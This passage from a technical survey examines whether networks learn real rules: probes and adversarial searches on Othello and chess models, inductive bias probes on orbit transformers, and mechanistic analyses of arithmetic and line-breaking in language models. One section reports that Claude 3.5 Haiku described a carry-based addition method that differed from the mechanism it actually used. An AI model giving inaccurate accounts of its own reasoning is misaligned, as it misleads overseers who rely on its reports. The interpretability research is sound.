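- When it forced an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the probe's board as well. For the random-game model, only 14% of these moves would have been legal on the misread board, so the misreading does not explain most of the errors.
- They computed the direction in which a small change to the final internal vector would most affect the board reading, and the direction that would most affect the next token. The two were almost at right angles in every model.
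- Training the probe together with the model made the board almost perfectly readable but did not make the moves much sounder. With 10 million random games, this probe was right on practically every square, and the strongest adversary still won 98% of games.

The last result matters most because it shows that a model can contain a correct, readable board and still make illegal moves, so an accurate probe does not prove that the model learned the rule. The right angles are weaker evidence, because two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

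Despite these results, the models may still use an internal representation of the board. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where the model has almost finished computing its move. Karvonen's probes were most accurate about three-quarters of the way through the network, and Li and colleagues got their best results by starting their edits in the middle layers. A model could use the board representation in those earlier layers and carry an unused copy to the last one. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models would test this directly.

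A probe shows that information about the state is present, and a successful edit shows that the model uses it in the positions tested. Neither shows that the model updates the state correctly in every game or always derives legal moves from it. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, tests whether models can recover the exact board from a list of moves. A high score would show that a model can track the board, but not that it chooses legal moves.

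### What a won game proves, and what a lost one leaves open

A single win for the adversary proves that the model is unsound, without requiring a threshold or an interpretation of the network's internals. Every win is an error by the model, whereas a counterexample in L* may only reveal an error in the proposed automaton.

An adversary's failure is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. The random-game model made no illegal move in 83% of games when tested with the moves it rated most likely, but the strongest adversary forced an illegal move in nearly all games. That adversary looks only one reply ahead and can be improved. When Balogh and Jelasity made it maximise the total probability of all illegal replies instead of the single most likely one, its success rate against the human-game model rose from 39% to 48%.

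The success rate is also a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use, since few opponents choose their moves to provoke an illegal reply. A tester still needs a sample of realistic games to estimate that failure rate.

The search requires the model's output probabilities and a program that decides whether a move is legal. Because it does not require a DFA, it also suits rules that no DFA can express, such as unlimited nesting. The search is practical for small models. A game against the random-game model took about 29 seconds on one H100 processor.

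The search needs a way to check legality, both to guide the adversary and to tell whether it has succeeded. Signals inside the network are not yet a good substitute for this check. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal Othello moves from how much the model's internal vector changed after each move, using only a collection of legal games for comparison. Their measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, or about 75% with a more elaborate representation of the vector, compared with 50% for guessing.

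## Planetary orbits: testing for a law by retraining on small datasets

A search for illegal moves works because every move is either legal or illegal, but predictions of planetary motion can't be checked this way. A model that correctly predicts where a planet will be next week may have learned Newton's law of gravitation, or it may fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions, as Johannes Kepler did in the early 1600s. Both rules can predict orbits equally well, but only Newton's law can also be used to calculate the force on the planet and the path of a cannonball.

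Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, base a test on this difference. They train the model further (fine-tune it) on a small dataset for a new task, then examine its predictions for cases the dataset leaves open. Many rules fit a small dataset, so these predictions depend on the model's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others. If the model uses Newton's law to make predictions, it should tend to learn rules that depend on the quantities in that law. This test, called an inductive bias probe, doesn't use the network's internal numbers, unlike the probes in earlier sections.

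### How the probe works

The simplest version is for tasks with finitely many states:

1. Postulate a state $\phi(x)$ for every input $x$. In a board game, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues give each state a 0 or a 1 at random and label 100 inputs accordingly. They repeat this 100 times.
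3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset $D$. Call the resulting predictions $m_D$.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on other inputs.

No single prediction is right or wrong, because a dataset leaves the labels of the states it omits open. But a copy that has learned a rule about states must give two inputs the same label if they share a state. If they do not, the labels should differ in some of the copies. The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and towards distinguishing state (D-IB) measure these two properties:

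$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(X) = m_D(X') \mid \phi(X) = \phi(X')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(X) = m_D(X') \mid \phi(X) \neq \phi(X')\big).$$

The probabilities are over random datasets and random pairs of inputs.

Suppose inputs a and b are in state A, and c and d are in state B. Each dataset contains only the labels of a and c. An invented model wrongly treats b as if it were in state B:

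| Label of A | Label of B | Ideal predictions for a, b, c, d | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The model gives a and b the same label in two of the four datasets, and c and d the same label in all four, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. For the four pairs from different states, the labels differ in 4 of 16 cases, so D-IB is 0.25.

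The ideal model has an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because two states receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that gives every input the same label has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. A model that guesses at random has the same D-IB as the ideal model but a lower R-IB.

The states of planets are lists of numbers, so two states can be nearly the same. Here the probe measures how close the copies' predictions for two inputs are on average:

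$$\hat I(x, x') = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(m_D(x) - m_D(x'))^2\big].$$

To find out how close the tested model's predictions should be, Vafa and colleagues fit a simple model, either linear or a very small network, to the same datasets but give it the true states as input. They call this simple model the oracle. They group pairs of inputs by how close the oracle's predictions are, then plot the average closeness of the tested model's predictions for each group. If the tested model extrapolates as the oracle does, the points lie on a 45-degree line.

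### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The orbit model is a transformer with 109 million weights. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems with one to ten planets each, about 20 billion tokens. Each sequence lists the positions of the planets and their star at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the sun, and made every bin a token.

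On new solar systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Their mean squared error was smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position, by a factor of about 6,000 one step ahead and about 1,000 a hundred steps ahead.

The state in this probe was a planet's position and velocity relative to the star, along with the masses of both. The labels in the small datasets were linear functions of these six numbers. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

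Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, training it on the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces poorly. A method that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true states predicted the forces well, so the task was feasible.

They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and looked for a formula that described its predictions. They used symbolic regression, a search through formulas built from a chosen set of operations that favours short formulas with small errors. Like automaton extraction, it turns a network's answers into a rule that a person can read. The operations here were addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentiation and taking the inverse, which are enough to write Newton's law:

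$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the star's mass and $r$ the distance between them. The search ran on five random samples of 1,000 predictions and returned five different formulas:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
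| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

From the look-up method's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A simpler reading is that its predictions do not follow any short formula. All five samples came from the same pool of test points, so if the predictions followed one formula, it would have fitted every sample. When no formula fits the whole pool, the search returns whichever one suits the sample. The second formula is practically a constant if masses are in units of the sun's mass, because no simulated planet exceeded 0.001 solar masses.

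Part of the force-strength task was also impossible to solve from the orbits alone, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a star. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The unknown masses also cannot explain the poor results for our own solar system, because there they scaled the forces separately for each planet. When they trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the probe result was again poor and the regression gave $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

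Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were tested on a smaller version of the force task. Each model received the positions in a two-body system and 10 of 450 force values, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, but these models are no longer current.

### States with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to grids like those that Adriaensen and Maene used, except that the marker can also stay in place and cannot move past the edge. The five kinds of network they tested scored high with two or three squares, but scores fell as the row grew. With five squares, every network's top prediction was legal every time, yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for the LSTM.

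In a row of five, the three middle squares all allow the same moves. For predicting the next move, telling these squares apart is less useful than telling them from the ends. Vafa and colleagues tested whether this mattered by calculating D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.63 on the first group and 0.71 on the second. The second score was higher in all five kinds of network, and also in Othello, where the transformer scored 0.46 and 0.63.

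The networks therefore tend to group states by their legal next moves, but they do not merge them completely. Complete merging would give a score of 0. The disc-dropping game showed the same weakness in next-move tests. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

They also report that models with better probe scores are better at learning new tasks about the Othello board, such as judging which colour has more discs, but their tables show the opposite. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and give its correlations with accuracy on three tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. All three are negative when recalculated from the tables, so models with higher ratios tended to do worse.

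For example, training the transformer on Othello games raised its accuracy at judging which colour has more discs to 96%, compared with 75% for a network that learned the task from scratch. But its R-IB was about 0.70 with or without that training, and its D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62. D-IB was probably higher without training because untrained networks give erratic answers, which raise D-IB. One untrained recurrent network scored 0.99 for D-IB and 0.23 for R-IB, by far the highest ratio, although it was among the worst at the new tasks.

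The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the tester uses. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for R-IB and 0.36 for D-IB. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. A single score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison model tested in the same way.

### Changing the design to get a force law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to how the transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 coordinate bins starts with a random vector, so the model has to learn during training which bins are close together. In the released model, a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from its vector only roughly ($R^2 = 0.86$, where 1 is perfect). Points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a model cannot compute the distance that the force depends on.

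They studied this problem in small transformers trained on sine waves. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the error in the recovered coordinates followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the coordinates equally accurate. The improvement slowed as the amount of data grew, so the formula cannot be used to estimate how much data 7,000 bins would need.

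The obvious alternative to bins is to give the transformer the coordinates as plain numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that when a model predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own predictions as input, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Bins limit this by rounding every prediction to an allowed value. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with slightly wrong input. With the best noise level, plain numbers gave more accurate orbits than the best choice of bins at every amount of data they tried.

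Even so, the force did not emerge clearly until they also limited how far back the model could look:

| Past positions the model can use | How well linear probes read the force ($R^2$) | How well they read the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the model represented the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler's approach requires. With two positions, it represented the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's approach because, for a short time step $\Delta t$,

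$$x_{i+1} \approx 2x_i - x_{i-1} + a_i\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. This also makes the result less surprising. The acceleration is a fixed linear combination of the two input positions and the correct answer, so a linear probe should find its components in any accurate model that keeps all three.

The new task was also easier because all of Liu and colleagues' orbits have the same star mass, so their experiment does not test whether a model learns how force depends on mass. In the original data, the star's mass varied from half to five times the sun's. Two positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity but not its star's mass, so a model that sees only two positions could not predict the original orbits accurately. Liu and colleagues looked for the force with linear probes, so their results do not show that the new model would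 pass the inductive bias probe.

### Why an accurate predictor may not need the force

The model with the long history predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represented the force. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its use of an ellipse, which draws on many positions and so is less affected by noise in any one of them. The ellipse was therefore the better rule for prediction alone.

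The same is true of the original training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other and computed each path from Kepler's equation, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A model that fitted ellipses and timed the motion correctly would make no errors on such data. It would be brittle only if it were used to predict forces or the paths of two planets that pull each other off course.

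A planet's position, its velocity and its star's mass determine the planet's elliptical orbit and its timing along it, and the orbit and timing together determine those three quantities. A model of ellipses can therefore contain all the information in the Newtonian state except the planet's own mass. It might still fail the probe, because labels that are linear functions of position and velocity can be complicated functions of an ellipse's parameters. The failure shows that the transformer does not readily learn simple functions of the Newtonian state, but not whether it uses ellipses, a collection of local rules or something else.

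### When fine-tuning changes the model

Fine-tuning may also damage what a tester wants to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of getting the force out of the transformer. They tested each on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
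| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers. The planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to read from the neurons that changed most, while mass did not. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned model's predictions correlated at about −0.9 with the true force. Internò and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned the physics and that fine-tuning erased it.

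The comparison supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, while the linear probe seems to have been trained on data as varied as the original training set, so the difference in scores may come partly from the data. Retraining only the last layer leaves the earlier layers intact, but it also did much worse than the probe, which suggests erasure is not the whole explanation.

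The evidence for Newton's law itself is also weak. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the linear probe's predictions, the best formula was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover sine term. In a simpler candidate, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force grows with distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to simulate a supernova but did so badly. Linear probes on the unchanged networks reached a correlation of at most about 0.2 with the explosion's internal energy, but fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71. Presumably, the network learned to estimate the energy while it was being fine-tuned.

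Vafa and colleagues can reply that they set out to test how a model learns new tasks, not what its internal numbers contain. Scientists who adapt such a model by fine-tuning will get the poor forces regardless of what a linear probe could have recovered beforehand. On this view the two results are compatible, much as the taxi model could contain an accurate map and still produce routes that did not fit the streets. But a failed inductive bias probe then depends on both the model and how it was adapted, and a gentler method, such as training a linear layer on the unchanged network, might give a different result.

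### What this offers when the law is unknown

A tester has to know the state of every input to generate the datasets and use the oracle. Vafa and colleagues name this as a limitation. They could not have tested whether networks group states by legal moves if they had not thought of that possibility. Liu and colleagues face the same limit, since they have to choose a quantity before training a linear probe to predict it.

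In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa describes the probe as a test bed. If a training method works well on problems with a known answer, researchers can have more confidence in it where the answer is unknown. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but a method that leads a model to recover the law of gravitation may still lead one to learn a shortcut on proteins.

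A search can sometimes find a quantity that nobody has named in advance. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained a network called DreamerV3 to predict video of a swinging pendulum. Without friction, the pendulum's energy stays the same throughout a swing but differs between swings. Bao searched for any function $C$ of the network's internal state with this property by minimising

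$$\frac{\text{average variance of } C \text{ within a trajectory}}{\text{total variance of } C}.$$

The search used no measurements of the pendulum. In three trained networks, the quantity it found correlated at about 0.97 with the true energy. It found no such quantity in networks trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy. These controls matter because six untrained networks gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91, so a high correlation alone would not have shown that a network had learned anything.

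When the trained networks predicted 50 frames without new video, the recovered quantity drifted. Holding it nearly constant reduced the prediction error by about 3% in all three networks, while random constraints of the same form usually increased the error. However, in one network, 3 of the 20 random constraints worked better than constraining the recovered quantity. The networks had apparently learned something close to conservation of energy, but their predictions without new video did not follow it.

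Bao's search replaces a specific law with the broader assumption that some quantity stays constant and that a polynomial of degree four or less in the network's main internal coordinates can describe it. The search would miss other kinds of law, and someone still has to recognise the result as energy.

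## Arithmetic and counting in language models: reading the mechanism

Researchers can also examine a network's weights and activations to work out what calculation it performs. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, is easiest on small networks that do only one task.

### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo 113, numbers return to 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and worked out how it adds them.

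The network represents each number as an angle on each of five circles and adds the angles. On the first circle, consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a full turn apart, so 100 lies at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. These angles add up to 210.3°, which is where 37 lies.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it adds angles with a standard identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

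It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is roughly

$$\sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \quad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

For the correct answer, all five cosines equal 1. A wrong answer may score almost as well on one circle, but it does badly on others. For 100 + 50, three of the candidates score as follows:

| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
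|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

(The real network gives the five circles slightly different weights.)

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions became much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70%. The description is therefore a little better than the network, like some of the automata extracted for the Tomita grammars. This discrepancy does no harm here because anyone can check all 12,769 pairs.

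Held-out accuracy can underestimate what a network has learned as well as overestimate it. The network soon fitted its training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data and then rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circular mechanism had been forming since about pass 1,400. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

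### Clocks, pizzas and mistaken readings

Other networks with perfect scores seem to add differently. For *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They use the name Clock for the method above and Pizza for a second one, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half their sum. The network can approximately double that angle using absolute values, which are easier for its neurons to compute than products.

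The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|.$$

For the pairs that are farthest apart, this factor is below 0.03, so the right answer scores barely higher than the others. Using several circles solves the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. One Pizza network got every sum right with six circles, but only 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it with one. Anyone who compresses such a network should therefore check the nearly opposite pairs first, even though the perfect test score gives no sign of a weakness there.

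Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular representations, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did.

Researchers also disagree about the networks that do use circles. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues released, along with hundreds of new ones. They build on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which proposed a single algorithm for all such networks. In the first layer of neurons, the supposed Clock network adds the two points just as the Pizza network does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally.

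This does not explain why, with all but one circle removed, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. The networks may share a first step and differ in later ones. Either way, a formula can closely fit a network's outputs without showing how the network computes them.

Analysing numbers in the wrong order can also make a mechanism look messier than it is. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime do so by adding exponents on a circle. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, their product is $3^5 = 5$. When the analysis orders the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain. Before this reordering, the networks seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested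 a less orderly method than the one for addition.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number, then copy the number that gets the most.

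A proof here consists of a program that calculates a figure from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this figure never exceeds the true accuracy. The program could simply run the network on every input, but knowing the mechanism allows shortcuts. For example, attention averages the contributions of the four numbers, so if the network picks the largest number over each of the others separately, it also picks it over a mixture of them. To certify the input 9, 40, 12, 30, the program can check simpler inputs such as 9, 40, 9, 30 and 12, 40, 12, 30. There are far fewer of these because each contains at most three different numbers.

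Shorter proofs rely on more of the mechanism. They treat attention as depending almost entirely on a number's size and assume the worst case for anything this approximation leaves out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy (average) | Growth in cost if the range of numbers doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 32 times |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 8 times |
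| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 4 times |
| The same, without one technique for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% | 4 times |

The savings in computation grow quickly with input length. With eight numbers instead of four, trying every input would take about 34 million times as much computation, while the formula for the second proof's computation grows only fourfold.

A proved bound on accuracy holds with certainty over all inputs, which no sample can guarantee, but it is much looser than a sample's estimate. If a network answered all 2,000 random inputs in a sample correctly, the rule of three would put its accuracy above 99.85% with 95% confidence. A proved lower bound of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers, while the average network makes about 13,000. A sample is therefore better for someone who only wants to know the accuracy. A proof can also test an explanation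 of the mechanism, because a poor explanation gives a loose bound. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, because the tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to compare two earlier teams' accounts of how the same kind of network combines permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects). They could not get a useful bound from either account. Using their own account, which combines parts of both, they proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, and did so three times faster than by trying every input. For the other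 55%, either the account does not fit or the proof method is too weak.

Compact proofs are hard to extend to larger networks because small unexplained errors accumulate. In practice these errors mostly cancel, but the bound must cover the worst case unless someone can rule it out. Even in the one-layer transformers, allowing for that case sometimes made the possible error so large that the bound was useless.

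*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a proof for a deeper network could work in principle. The proof would describe each layer by its features, which are recurring patterns in the network's internal numbers, and set an upper limit on how much each layer can magnify the error from the one before. If every layer could double the error, 20 layers could magnify it about a million times.

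*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a more limited result for image models. It finds a small part of the network that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a chosen region of inputs, though both could still be wrong there.

### Sums from many narrow rules

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and the mechanisms researchers have found in them are less tidy than those in networks trained only on arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, all released between 2021 and 2024. It tested them on short problems such as 226 − 68, in which each number is a single token.

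In the smaller Llama 3 model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network then raise the scores of possible answers. One of these neurons responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when, for instance, the first number is even.

None of these rules gives the answer alone, but together they can. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another those from 120 to 160, and a third those ending in 8. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

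About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation, and 91% of these fitted at least one type of rule. Two experiments show that the model depends on them:

- Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the problems that the rule covers. It did less damage on other problems.
- In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a problem reduced accuracy almost to zero, at every stage of training they examined. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less harm.

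The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that too few rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more rules applied to the wrong ones on average. Those rules supported the correct answer slightly less strongly, but the difference is too small to help predict which problems the model will miss.

As with the Othello models, a collection of narrow rules could still give the right answer in every case. The researchers also identified the types of rule by inspection, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the match exceeded 60%. Nikankin and colleagues add that models which read numbers one digit at a time may work differently, so these results need checking before they are applied to newer models.

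### Tracing 36 + 59

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, adds numbers using a mixture of rough and exact rules. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how it adds 36 and 59, using a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes in detail. The researchers first train a replacement model, which imitates the original's neurons with about 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, which shows which features contributed to the answer and through which other features.

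The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds the last digit from the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The graph describes an imitation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in the original model. The last-digit feature is also active in other contexts, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model gets the year by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature sets the last digit.

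When asked how it had reached 95, the model described a different method, in which it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that exchange contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Although this is one example from an older model, it shows that a model's account of its rule can be wrong even when its answer is right.

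Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.

If the account of 36 + 59 is right, a rough estimate that is off by more than five should produce an answer that is wrong by ten but has the correct last digit. A tester could look for sums on which the estimate is poor and check whether the errors have this form.

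### Counting characters for line breaks

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, then made and tested a prediction of this kind. The model has to break the line when the next word will not fit, but it receives tokens of varying length and no character counts. In one example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

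The model works this out in several steps:

1. Attention heads in the first layers look back to the last line break and estimate how many characters have followed it. The model represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions.
2. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. One head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but together they separate all the distances that matter.
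3. Near the end of the network, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it expects to write. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary roughly separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that hold the count, predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. When they replaced the count with a different one, the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly.

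They then examined what the counting heads do on other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, the symbols @@ mark a point after which a new line of code may begin, and some of the heads attended to @@ instead of the previous line break. This suggested that @@ might disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning.

The learned rule is brittle. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the aluminum passage while keeping the line length the same, the heads divided their attention between @@ and the real line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line correctly. The symbols also caused errors when the model had to identify which of two pieces of text was shorter.

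### Why a predicted failure is stronger evidence

Predicting that the model would fail on @@ was a stronger test than finding one of several possible explanations afterwards, because the prediction could have been wrong. It came from the behaviour of particular heads and picked out one string from the thousands of possible two-character strings. The attention heads that predicted bracket rules were less informative, because they helped to predict failures only on a kind of string that the researchers already had.

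The expected failure would be weak evidence if almost any change caused it, so Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most pairs only moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 79%, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs badly disrupted the line-break prediction, and most of these occur in code or separate items, such as >> and }}. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

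Another possible explanation is that symbols from code lead the model to predict a different kind of text, in which lines do not have a fixed width. The shift in attention and the errors in comparing lengths make a disrupted count more likely, but most of the evidence comes from variations on a single passage. Repeating the test on many passages, and restoring the heads' normal attention while @@ is present, would help distinguish the two explanations.

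Finding the mechanism took a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the counts with probes and made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities in the wrong places. For example, they expected to find the line width throughout the text, but the model represents it only at line breaks. A linear probe could also have misled them, because it predicted the character count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$) even though the model stores the count along a curve and uses the curve's bends to tell nearby counts apart.

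The researchers made progress only after they searched for features with a method that did not require naming the quantities in advance. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear when the researchers tested them on texts wrapped at known widths from 15 to 150 characters.

Ten of these features each cover a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. They mark stretches of the same curve, although they can look like separate rules at first. Some of the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe might also be parts of a simpler mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues cite other studies which found that language models arrange numbers in a helix. This would let the models add by rotation, much as the small networks do.

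Gurnee and colleagues could find the curve because a program can count characters and label every position in a text. They expect this approach to be much harder for concepts that are less easy to measure. Even for line breaks, they have not worked out how the model estimates the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles long words that span several tokens.

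## Text classifiers for which no rule is written down

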